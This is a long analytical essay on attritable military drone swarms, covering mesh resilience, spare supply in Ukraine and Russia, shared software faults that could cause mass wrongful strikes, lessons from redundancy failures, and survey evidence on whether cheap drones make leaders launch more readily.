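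In *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) described a "targeting mesh" in which several aircraft would observe each target, so the mesh could locate targets even when many individual observations failed. If the aircraft were cheap enough, the United States could replace them faster than the enemy shot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles. They called their evaluation preliminary.

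The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports more detail from a 2022 talk by David Ochmanek. RAND's scenario had 1,000 aircraft over the strait, each always within 10 kilometres of another. The researchers examined eight classes of radio against jammers of varying strength and distance, and concluded that even intense jamming could not break links that short in the 5G frequency bands. Each aircraft would also process most of its sensor data on board, so it would need to send very little.

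This is reasonable evidence that a dense mesh could keep communicating under jamming, but weaker evidence that it could tolerate losses. Neither Ochmanek, in his talk as reported, nor Hoehn and Shanker say how many aircraft the mesh could lose before it stopped finding ships. Losses could also disrupt communication, because the radio result assumed neighbours within 10 kilometres, and every loss leaves a wider gap. The evidence also comes from simulations and wargames with notional aircraft. When Ochmanek presented the concept at one Air Force wargame, the officials judging it were sceptical, and one asked who would control hundreds of drones. He replied that software would do it, much as it directs Uber drivers in Manhattan.

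When the gaps grow too wide, a swarm can split into clusters that cannot reach one another. Jiao, Li and colleagues simulated 8,000 cases of heavy damage that had this effect in *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (2026). The surviving drones could reconnect only by flying closer together, which tends to reduce the area they cover. The paper's method tries to limit that bunching. However, it assumes that every surviving drone can still report to a ground station, whereas Hamilton and Ochmanek wanted a mesh that depended on nothing outside itself.

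### How a swarm recovers from losses

Horaira (2026) measured recovery more directly in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*. The simulation had 34 drones holding a pattern of 34 positions ranked by importance. No drone had a count of how many others were still working, and a destroyed drone sent no warning. Each drone kept broadcasting a claim to its position, and the others treated the position as free once the claim had faded.

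Horaira then removed half the swarm without warning. The survivors moved into the more important positions and redrew the pattern at half its original density. With either of the two best control methods, they filled at least 90% of those positions within 400 time steps in 96% to 100% of runs. The median recovery took 116 to 188 steps, or roughly 12 to 19 seconds at ten steps a second. After a 75% loss, 71% to 96% of runs succeeded, depending on the method and its tuning. The swarm was therefore still useful after its losses, though it did less than before.

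Spare drones made recovery much faster. In a version with 44 drones for 34 positions, Horaira's method filled the gaps left by a 25% loss in a median of 37 steps, compared with 64 for a central planner with perfect information. Horaira thinks this is probably because the spares were already near the pattern, so where a force keeps its spares may matter as much as how many it has.

Even so, a swarm cannot fill a gap before its members detect it. In Horaira's method, a dead drone's claim took about 79 steps to fade, about 40% of the typical recovery time after losing half the swarm. A shorter wait would speed up repairs, but drones with poor radio links would more often look dead. With more lost messages and shorter radio range, the survivors filled only about four-fifths of the important positions within 400 steps. The simulation also had no enemy adjusting its attacks to the swarm's behaviour,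 so real recoveries would probably be slower.

### Whether the spares are there

All these models begin with the drones already in place, but in a long war replacements have to keep arriving. Suppose the twelve-drone mission flies every day, and the survivors return safely. It loses six drones a day on average, so six replacements a day will sustain it. If only three a day arrive, the group shrinks towards six drones, and its chance of success falls from 93% to 34%.

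Even six new drones a day provide no reserve. If deliveries stop, about six drones are left for the second day and three for the third, when the mission needs four. A force that uses drones as fast as it receives them becomes more dependent on supply, even though it depends less on each drone. It has no slack, so any interruption at the factory soon affects the front.

Ukraine shows how large that supply can become. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine was expected to make 6 to 7 million small first-person-view attack drones for the year, or more than 500,000 a month.

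Figures for consumption are much less reliable. Giordano and Bitterman, writing in Small Wars Journal the same month, said that Ukraine routinely used more than 10,000 first-person-view and tactical drones a month. At the expected rate of production, Ukraine would replace that many in less than a day, so it either has a huge reserve or, more plausibly, uses far more than 10,000 a month. Russian losses also suggest high consumption. Ukraine shot down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August, about 770 a day (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). That count leaves out drones that crashed or that jamming brought down.

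Orders can also outpace deliveries. Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, but deliveries rose only about 3.7 times (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Since it also plans to launch 1,000 a day, the increase would add firepower but no reserve.

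Russia appears to have slack in its drone supply but none in its missile supply. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russia fires missiles about as fast as it replaces them. The same article says Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones for the year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports a reserve of about 10,000 piston-engined strike drones. If the order is mainly for drones of that kind, the reserve equals about five weeks of deliveries, enough to absorb a bombed factory or a late shipment of engines.

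Russia may be building a second reserve of jet-powered drones. Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026) puts output of jet-powered Shaheds at about 3,000 a month and launches at 1,400 between the start of June and mid-August. UNITED24 Media puts output at 2,000 a month. If either rate had held all summer, launches would still have been well below production. All these figures come from Ukrainian sources, which have only a partial view of Russian factories and depots.

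A stockpile also has to stay usable. The RAND report that ScienceBlog summarises suggests treating autonomous aircraft like missiles, which a force can store for years and test occasionally. But Giordano and Bitterman warn that a force would have to update the software on thousands of drones at the pace of combat and pay for hardened, dispersed storage. Without those updates, the enemy might already know how to jam drones stockpiled in peacetime.

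Where spare drones are kept matters most in the Pacific. Ochmanek thought US and allied forces might have only a week to ten days to defeat an invasion of Taiwan. Factories could contribute little in that time, and ships carrying replacements would have to cross contested waters, so the only slack would be the drones already within range on the first day. In *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a RAND study of lessons from Ukraine, Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues reach a related conclusion about long wars, that production decisions made in advance could determine battlefield results.

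A reserve that is large enough on average can still run out when many drones need replacing at once. Ramesh and Thomas (2026), in *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand*, studied civilian drones that need replacing while their batteries recharge. Drones that take off together and fly similar routes run low on battery at about the same time, so requests for spares come in bursts. With a reserve sized by a standard formula that allowed a 1% chance of finding no spare at each request, only 69.9% of missions were completed in the hardest case. A larger buffer raised this to 99.8%. Under their rule, ten drones need fifty spares if each takes a little over three times as long to recover as it spends flying. Combat losses are less regular than flat batteries, but drones launched in a salvo may also need replacing all at once.

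Finally, a large force can still have very little slack. ScienceBlog describes a RAND calculation in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as a drone. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, which multiplies a side's quality by the square of its numbers. The fighters score 810,000 and the drones 902,500. The break-even point is 900 drones, so losing just over fifty before the battle, to a storm or a delayed shipment, would reverse the result. If the drones won a fight to the finish, only about 300 would be left.

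Ready spares therefore loosen one link, between losing a drone and failing the mission, but only to the extent that the force has more drones than the mission needs, close enough to use and up to date enough to work. The models measure the effects of losing drones, so they don't cover a drone that stays in the air and attacks the wrong target.

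## What spare drones leave tightly coupled

When a drone crashes, a spare can usually replace it before the loss does much harm to the mission. But a drone that fires at the wrong vehicle may kill everyone inside within seconds, and a spare cannot undo that. Spare drones therefore compensate for lost drones much better than for wrong actions.

### Lost drones and wrong strikes

Spares loosen the link between a lost drone and a failed mission, but not the link between a wrong action and its consequences. After a mistaken strike, a second drone could guide an ambulance to the wreck, but nobody can delay the result or substitute a different one once the warhead has exploded.

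Any slack between a wrong action and its consequences has to come before the strike, as time to notice the mistake and a working way to stop the attack. If a drone circles for ten minutes before striking, an operator may realise that the supposed missile launcher is a fuel lorry. A spare drone can add to this slack if the commander uses it to look at the target from another angle. If the commander instead arms it and sends it to find its own targets, it could also strike the wrong one.

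The loosening claim does not account for this difference. Its premises are about losing and replacing units, but its conclusion is that the whole force is less tightly coupled. A force could absorb the loss of half its drones and still be unable to stop the other half from attacking a friendly convoy.

### One fault that stops every drone

Spares make the mission less dependent on any one drone, but they don't protect it from a fault that all the drones share. The twelve-drone mission's success rate of about 93% assumes that the drones fail independently. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared fault, such as a bad software update, stops all twelve, the mission's overall chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.927, or about 83%.

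| Drones sent | Success if all failures are independent | Success with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 57% |
| 12 | 93% | 83% |
| 16 | 99% | 89% |
| 24 | 99.99% | 89.99% |

No number of extra drones can raise the chance above 90%. Doubling the force from 12 to 24 would add about seven percentage points, and then increasing it to a thousand would add almost nothing more.

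*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts how rocket engineers ran into this problem in 1996, when Europe's Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up. Its guidance computer had shut down because the software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup took over, reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later.

A shared fault can also come from outside. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument failure. The engines restarted after the plane descended out of the ash, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

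Downer's broader argument is about how engineers know a system is reliable. If two independent parts each fail one time in 10,000, both will fail together one time in 100 million. Laboratory tests could not confirm so low a figure, so engineers get it by multiplying the two rates, which works only if the parts are independent. The 10% in the drone example would be just as hard to measure, because testing drones one at a time shows how often each fails, but not how often they would all fail together.

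Some shared faults develop without anyone changing the software. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) points out that recognition software can become less accurate during a long war, for example when an army changes its uniforms. Every drone with the same software would then become less accurate at about the same time but, unlike the Ariane computers, would keep operating.

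### A hundred drones and one expected mistake

Suppose a force sends out 100 armed drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the faults are independent, the force should expect one such attack on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Now suppose all the drones share software, and a single fault in it has a 1% chance of making them all attack wrongly. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still one, but there is a 1% chance of 100 at once.

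| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

A hundred wrongful attacks in an hour could start a war that a hundred spread over several years would not. An official who looked only at the average would think these forces equally safe, and one who counted only missions with a mistake would prefer the force with the shared fault.

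The shared fault is also harder to discover. After fifty missions, the force with independent faults would have made about fifty mistakes, giving its engineers plenty to investigate. The force with the shared fault would have about a 60% chance of a perfect record. Its commanders could reasonably, but wrongly, take that as evidence that the drones were ready for wider use.

Adding drones makes matters worse in both cases. With 200 drones, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises to two. The chance of at least one rises to 87% if the faults are independent. If the fault is shared, the chance stays at 1%, but twice as many drones would attack wrongly.

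These figures assume that nobody intervenes. If a supervisor needs half an hour to recognise the problem and ground the remaining drones, the shared fault causes three or four wrongful attacks when the drones attack ten minutes apart, and a hundred when they all attack within a minute.

### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, based an argument on that delay. He judged a failing weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person corrected it, which depends on its explosive power, ammunition, range and speed of attack. Because identical weapons probably have identical flaws, he thought militaries should add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at one time.

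Scharre compared several weapons that could use the same seeker to find enemy radars. An operator fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and the missile flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a single-use loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before diving into a radar. A faulty Harpy has more time and space than a HARM to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep firing missiles until it ran out.

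A single expendable drone can therefore be less dangerous than an attritable one that carries several missiles. But expendable drones are cheap, and a force that can afford a hundred of them could make a hundred wrong strikes. Reusable drones bring a risk of their own, because a commander can send them on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. Scharre warned that a fully autonomous one might in effect decide to start the fighting.

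Scharre considered it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make precisely the same mistake, and saw this variety in human error as a natural protection against mass failure. Copies of a program lack that protection because they share the same flaws. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

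Large numbers also make rare errors common. Scharre noted that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces could mean hundreds of such incidents in a campaign with millions of encounters. Drone wars have since reached that scale. If Ukraine flew 500,000 small attack drones a month, roughly its expected output, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 flights would mean about 50 errors a month.

In war, an enemy is also looking for the fault. It might break into the drones' software, feed them false data, or learn their habits and exploit them, which Scharre called "behavioral hacking". A fixed probability such as 1% is then misleading, because an enemy who found the fault could wait to trigger it until most of the force was in the air. Tolerating losses may help the enemy find the fault, since hundreds of lost drones leave it many copies to examine.

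Scharre was writing mostly about weapons that did not yet exist, and he relied heavily on comparisons with nuclear plants, spacecraft and stock markets. His argument applies less to a drone with its own pilot, who can refuse to attack even if every drone in the force has the same software fault. It becomes stronger as software takes over the choice of targets.

### Faults that someone already knew about

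Scharre followed Perrow in treating some accidents as inevitable. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this explanation often misses causes that people knew about and could have fixed.

Specialists did not prioritize their fix for the timing error behind the failed Patriot interception at Dhahran in 1991, because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer long enough between restarts for the error to matter. Better contact between the programmers and the soldiers might have corrected that assumption. Ding traces such gaps between programmers and users to development in which users see the software only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

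Ding finds a similar pattern in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. Operators regularly disabled the ship's touch-screen controls to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

This is a good reason not to call every software accident inevitable, but it does not show how many are preventable. Ding studied three accidents in detail, all American, and accepts that Perrow's theory fits one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns fairly well. In that shootdown, neighbouring radars produced false missile tracks.

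A fixable fault can still be shared across systems. Any Patriot battery that ran the same software for as long would presumably have developed the same error. Ding's argument therefore gives reason to hope that shared faults can become rarer, but not that they will be smaller when they occur.

It also depends on people noticing the early signs, which tolerated losses can obscure. In the twelve-drone mission, the force expects to lose six drones, but it will lose eight or more about 19% of the time by chance alone. If a software fault brought down two extra drones, the spares would keep the mission going and the extra losses would hardly stand out. The commander might blame jamming, and the same fault might later send a drone towards the wrong target.

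### When more protection backfires

The political scientist Scott Sagan had already warned about relying on extra units. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure through common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

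Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains the common-cause problem with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine helps if the first stops, but any engine could catch fire and destroy the aircraft, so adding engines reduces one danger while increasing another. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might secretly be working for the attackers.

Shirking happens when people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

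Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas in a simulation of a site with eight guards that needed ten. Managers hired more whenever security seemed too low. When the simulation included the common-cause problem, security rose at first and then fell before reaching its target, because the managers could not properly control the larger force. Shirking alone wasted guards without making the site less secure. A force with twice the guards it needed had only about 10% more power than one with exactly enough. But shirking made the common-cause problem worse, because it led managers to hire even more guards. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, though it left the site more exposed.

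Security held up much better when the managers' capacity to control the guards grew with the force. The simulation relies on assumptions about how guards behave and uses no data from real sites, so it is better evidence that Sagan's warning is coherent than that it is correct.

Bunn (2004) shows in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* how much depends on such assumptions. Sagan's illustration of shirking started with one guard who was 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined, so six guards would be useless. Bunn suggested multiplying by 0.85 each time instead, which still allows for considerable shirking. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, five guards would succeed about 56% of the time under Sagan's rule and 92% under Bunn's. Nobody had published data that could settle which rule was more accurate,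 and Bunn proposed collecting some from mock attacks.

Bunn also observed that a larger force can more easily withstand a single traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. A larger drone fleet should likewise be better able to withstand the capture or malfunction of one drone, but a software fault shared by every drone would be like all twenty guards changing sides together.

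Sagan's common-cause argument applies to drones most directly. Each extra drone makes the mission more likely to succeed but adds another chance of a serious wrong strike. Drones do not shirk, but the people who program and operate them may. A programmer might count on the operator to catch a bad target, while the operator assumes the programmer tested the software thoroughly. Overcompensation applies only if commanders accept more risk because they have spares, which is close to what the restraint claim asserts. Ghaffarzadegan's result about control also applies fairly clearly, because a force that buys more drones without adding people to test and monitor them resembles the site that hired too many guards.

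### Drones that share information

Sharing information helps drones replace one another, but it can also make the group more complex in Perrow's sense. Twelve drones form 66 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most designs limit which drones exchange messages, but engineers still cannot test every combination of messages, delays and failures.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, but usefully distinguished failures that cascade from one part to another from failures with a common external cause. A storm that grounds every drone is a common external cause. Shared information makes cascades possible. Suppose one drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and sends that label to two others, whose software gives it some weight. An operator may then see three drones agree when only one made the identification independently.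 Requiring several drones to observe each target protects against error only if they reach their conclusions separately.

Something similar may have contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* describes evidence that, when the Vincennes and another US ship were tracking the same aircraft, the combat system automatically changed the airliner's track number. The old number then went to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received that plane's data, which would explain why several of them thought the climbing airliner was descending. Ding adds that the developers should have foreseen the danger and provided an alert.

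Operators may find interactions like these hard to see. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that complex systems can contain feedback loops that operators have to infer because they cannot observe them directly. According to the paper, autonomous weapons will probably be both complex and tightly coupled.

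Cutting the links between drones would leave some complexity, because the drones would still react to the enemy's machines. Scharre compared this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when a US share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Officials initially blamed an automated sale that interacted with other firms' trading programs, though researchers still dispute the causes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a war.

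Communication can also reduce danger by letting a drone report a fault and an operator call off an attack. Its overall effect probably depends on what the drones share. A targeting error has many more ways to spread when drones exchange target identifications than when they exchange only their positions to avoid collisions.

### Varied software, staged release and separate links

A force could protect itself from shared faults by using different software on different drones. Suppose half the drones run one program and half run another, and each program has an independent 10% chance of a fault that stops every drone using it. The mission still needs four survivors.

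| Drones sent | Success with one program | Success with two programs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 81% |
| 16 | 89% | 92% |
| 24 | 90% | 98% |

Variety raises the chance of success above the 90% ceiling, but only if each half of the force is large enough to do the job alone. With just twelve drones, variety slightly reduces that chance, because six drones are often too few.

Running different programs on different drones limits how many wrongful attacks one fault can cause, but it doesn't reduce the expected number. If 100 drones share a program with a 1% chance of a fault that makes them all attack wrongly, the expected number of wrongful attacks is one. It is still one if the drones are divided equally between two such programs that fail independently. The chance of a disaster roughly doubles to 2%, but it will almost always involve 50 drones instead of 100. The chance of all 100 failing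 together falls to 1 in 10,000.

Using two programs means writing, testing and updating a second one, and it may make it harder for drones to take over one another's work. The benefit may also be smaller than calculated, because the two programs can share a map, a chip or a set of training images, and a mistake in any of these could affect both.

Releasing drones in stages limits how many are exposed to a new fault at once. A commander could send ten drones first and the other ninety only after seeing how the ten behaved. If the fault appears immediately and someone notices it, the worst case falls from 100 wrongful attacks to ten. But ten drones are much easier to shoot down than a hundred, and they warn the enemy that more may be coming. The force would give up some of the mass that made cheap drones attractive.

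Engineers can release software updates in stages too. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a US Air Force team called Kessel Run repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. According to Ding, the team tested the changes in a separate digital copy and got feedback from the people using the tool. This suggests that careful testing can be fairly quick, though a planning tool can tolerate more errors than a weapon. Ding doubts that such rapid methods suit the most dangerous systems. Each hour of testing also leaves drones without the update exposed to whatever jamming it was meant to defeat. A trial over friendly territory might not reveal a fault triggered by a date, a place or an enemy signal.

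Separate links can shorten the delay before someone can intervene. Scharre thought that a person who had to approve each attack could act like a stock market's circuit breaker, so that one mistaken attack would not automatically lead to more. This works only if the person exercises judgement and the command to stop gets through. Crews of existing automated defences can physically switch them off, but a distant operator depends on software and radio. A single fault or hack could both cause the attacks and block the command to stop them. A second radio with its own simple shut-off circuit would make that less likely, but it would add weight and expense to a drone whose main advantage is its price.

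A stop command that reaches every drone also creates a new shared weakness, because an enemy who learned to imitate it could ground the whole force. Scharre thought it was not worth cutting the links after launch to keep hackers out, because malicious software could still get in during maintenance and operators would lose any chance of regaining control.

Designers must also decide what a drone does when it loses contact. Scharre described three settings: a "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, a "fail-dangerous" drone can also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" drone can go on finding and attacking new targets. The fail-safe setting tightens the link between lost communications and a failed mission, because a jammed drone can't attack any new target. The fail-deadly setting loosens that link but leaves nobody able to stop a mistaken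 attack. In 2023 Hicks promised that Replicator drones would keep working when an enemy cut their communications, which is compatible with any of the three settings.

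## The cost of a loss as a brake on launching and retaliating

The restraint claim holds that people hesitate to launch a drone partly because they might lose something they value, so a force that cares less about its losses will launch more often. The same indifference could also make retaliation less likely, since a government has less reason to hit back over the loss of a drone it cares little about. Cheap drones could therefore cause more confrontations while making each one less dangerous.

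### The launch argument

The argument about launching has four steps:

1. Fear of losing people or valuable equipment deters commanders and political leaders from sending forces into danger.
2. Cheap uncrewed aircraft reduce that fear.
3. Commanders and leaders will therefore send them on missions they would otherwise have refused.
4. More launches will bring more accidents, shootdowns and crises.

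Few people would dispute the first step, though fear of loss is only one reason for refusing a mission. A leader who thinks a raid is illegal or unlikely to work can refuse it even if no pilot is at risk. The third step therefore applies only to missions that leaders would otherwise refuse for fear of loss. The fourth assumes that incidents per launch do not fall enough to cancel out the extra launches.

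The second step combines two changes that usually arrive together: the aircraft has no crew, and it costs less.

### A missing crew and a low price

An article in Lawfare on drones that probe other countries' airspace illustrates how easily the effect of cheaper aircraft can be confused with the effect of removing the risk to a pilot. In the last century, an intruder might have used a Cessna, which was fairly expensive and put its pilot at risk. Today's intruder can buy a quadcopter online and fly it from a safe distance. Because probing has become both cheaper and safer, a rise in incursions would not show which change caused it.

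*Game of Drones* reports on a 2015 wargame by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It lists the absence of a pilot and the lower cost as separate reasons why drones change behaviour, but the game did not test them separately. Four teams played a dozen scenarios with access to both drones and crewed forces. Teams representing states often treated drones as relatively expendable, and used them where crewed aircraft might have been too risky or too costly. The report concludes that drones lowered the tactical risk of an operation but raised the strategic and political risk, because they made states more likely to enter a conflict.

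If commanders launch drones more readily than crewed aircraft only because no crew is at risk, attritable drones weaken restraint no more than an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that can cost $130 million. A low price has its own effect only if commanders would send a $35,000 drone where they would hold back an expensive one.

Attritable drones could lead to more launches in two ways. Commanders might regret each loss less, which is the psychological effect proposed in the restraint claim. They might also have more drones to send. An air force with six drones cannot fly 500 missions a day, even if its commanders don't mind losing them.

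### What officers and the public would launch

The best experimental evidence on launching tests the effect of having no crew aboard. In the doctoral dissertation *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019), a political scientist and US Air Force officer, asked 78 US military officers to imagine that a hostile state had started developing chemical weapons and that the United States was planning to destroy the production site. Lin-Greenberg randomly told each officer that the mission would use special operations troops, crewed bombers or drones. In every version, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the US force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success.

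He put the same question to 303 members of the American public. In a second survey, he asked 1,609 people whether they approved of the government's plan, and also varied the chance of success.

| Force | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approval if success is likely | Public approval if success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 53% | 16% |
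| Crewed bombers | 31% | 52% | 61% | 20% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

The officers were about twice as willing to launch with drones as with crewed bombers. A third of the drone group cited the low risk to US forces to explain their answer, and one wrote that drones were "expendable to achieve a national interest". Each group had only 25 to 27 officers, so the true percentages could be quite different, but the gap between drones and ground troops is too large to attribute to chance.

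In the first public survey, the type of force made no statistically significant difference. Lin-Greenberg suggests that respondents may have cared so much about stopping chemical weapons that they gave little thought to the means. Members of the public are also more used to approving a plan than deciding whether to launch one, and in the second survey people did prefer drones. But they cared even more about success, as a crewed mission that would probably work had more support than a drone mission that would probably fail. This suggests that people still care whether a mission is sensible when it has no crew.

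Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which seven teams, mostly of people with military experience, planned a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. They could send an MQ-1 Predator drone or an MC-12, a crewed aircraft with similar sensors. Six teams chose the drone alone, and the seventh sent both. All seven talked about avoiding American casualties. Since the teams had to send something, the game shows that they preferred drones to crewed aircraft, but it doesn't show whether having drones would lead them to fly missions they would otherwise have skipped.

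The discussions do show that commanders don't become careless just because an aircraft has no crew. Three teams looked for ways to protect the drone. One considered a fighter escort but decided it would be too provocative, and another tried to limit the drone's time in danger. The third planned a route around the enemy's air defences, varied the time of day and kept the drone high and far from its target, even though this would probably produce poorer images. This care may partly reflect the price of a Predator, which is just over $4 million, or about 115 times that of a $35,000 LUCAS one-way attack drone, and nobody has run the same game with an aircraft that cheap.

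A larger survey produced results similar to the officers' answers. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports that researchers questioned 259 Americans, 656 people with an interest or background in defence, and 263 Indians. The scenario was a territorial dispute in which any aircraft sent into the disputed area had a 50% chance of being lost. All three groups were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The researchers did not vary the price of the aircraft in this survey either.

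### What a low price might add

The evidence that price matters by itself is mostly economic. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article published by the US Army War College, applies Jevons's paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that Britain's demand for coal rose as steam engines became more efficient. Each task needed less coal, but cheaper power led more people to use engines, and for more purposes, which increased coal use by more than the efficiency saved.

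Davis sees the same process in military electronics. A satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13% of what the US Army's portable model cost in 1980. Armies responded by putting receivers and other sensors into far more equipment, rather than just saving the money. They may be tempted to do the same with weapons. By Davis's estimate, the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 first-person-view drones, enough for 13 hits even if only one drone in ten succeeds.

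This is a good reason to expect armies to use more drones during a war as the price falls, but it is much weaker evidence that they will start more fights. Davis's main example is Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion and would presumably use as many weapons as it could get.

In Small Wars Journal, James Giordano and John Bitterman argue for a more direct effect on judgement. They think that when a force plans to lose drones, the habit of accepting losses can shape how it plans whole campaigns and lead commanders to favour numbers over careful choice of targets. The escalation risks could build up without anyone weighing them together. This is plausible, but they present no survey, experiment or launch records to support it. Their broad definition of a loss also suggests a remedy. A commander who counted what an enemy could learn from a captured drone, as well as its price,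 would have more reason to hesitate.

Low costs may also make threats more believable. Deterrence theorists have usually assumed that an expensive commitment, such as moving troops, shows resolve because a bluffer would not make one. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes political scientist Amy Zegart's argument that a cheap campaign can be more credible because the attacker can sustain it. She based the research on surveys of 259 experienced foreign military officers at two US military colleges between 2015 and 2017.

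If Zegart is right, low costs could lead a state to launch more by keeping a campaign going for longer, but they could also lead a weaker opponent to give in before the first strike. Her argument is about states with armed drones confronting states without them, and about advanced uncrewed fighter jets rather than quadcopters. Such jets are cheap compared with an army, but they are not necessarily attritable. Officers' beliefs about threats are also only indirect evidence of how often governments would launch.

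Players in the CNAS wargame saw resolve differently, and some avoided drones because sending one suggested hesitancy. One team preferred a crewed patrol aircraft in a maritime dispute because an opponent that interfered with it would more clearly be the aggressor. The two findings may be compatible. A government that can keep striking for months may look determined, while one that sends an uncrewed aircraft to a tense border may look unwilling to risk its people. In the second situation, leaders have a reason to keep using crewed aircraft.

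### Air defences as a limit on launches

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann doubt that drones change decisions about force as much as critics fear. Their central objection is that drones are vulnerable to air defences, so they will rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states. A drone that never reaches its target is of little use to a leader, even if losing it has no political consequences.

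In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued that the effect of drones depends on the setting. They considered six settings, including counterterrorism, wars between states, border crises and the repression of a country's own citizens. They expected drones to matter most where nobody could shoot them down. In border disputes, they thought surveillance drones might even prevent fighting by making surprise attacks harder.

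Autocrats have sometimes failed to crush protests because large numbers of soldiers refused to fire on fellow citizens. This form of restraint has nothing to do with the cost of a loss. With drones, a ruler needs to persuade far fewer people and can choose the most loyal.

*Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, reports the conclusion that drones lower the barrier to using force at home and in uncontested airspace. It also reports that the United States carried out about 50 counterterrorism drone strikes from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014. The increase fits the argument that drones make states more willing to launch strikes, although a change of president and of strategy could also explain much of it. The Predators and Reapers that carried out such strikes cost millions of dollars each,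 so if they lowered the threshold for force, they did so without being cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

Attritable drones weaken the sceptics' practical objection. A single slow drone sent past modern air defences will probably be lost, but a force that sends a hundred may accept losing ninety. Horowitz and colleagues were writing about the drones of 2016, and they named swarms among the developments that could make drones more important in wars between states. Their assessment is therefore better evidence about small numbers of expensive drones than about large numbers of attritable ones.

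### One lost aircraft, seven teams

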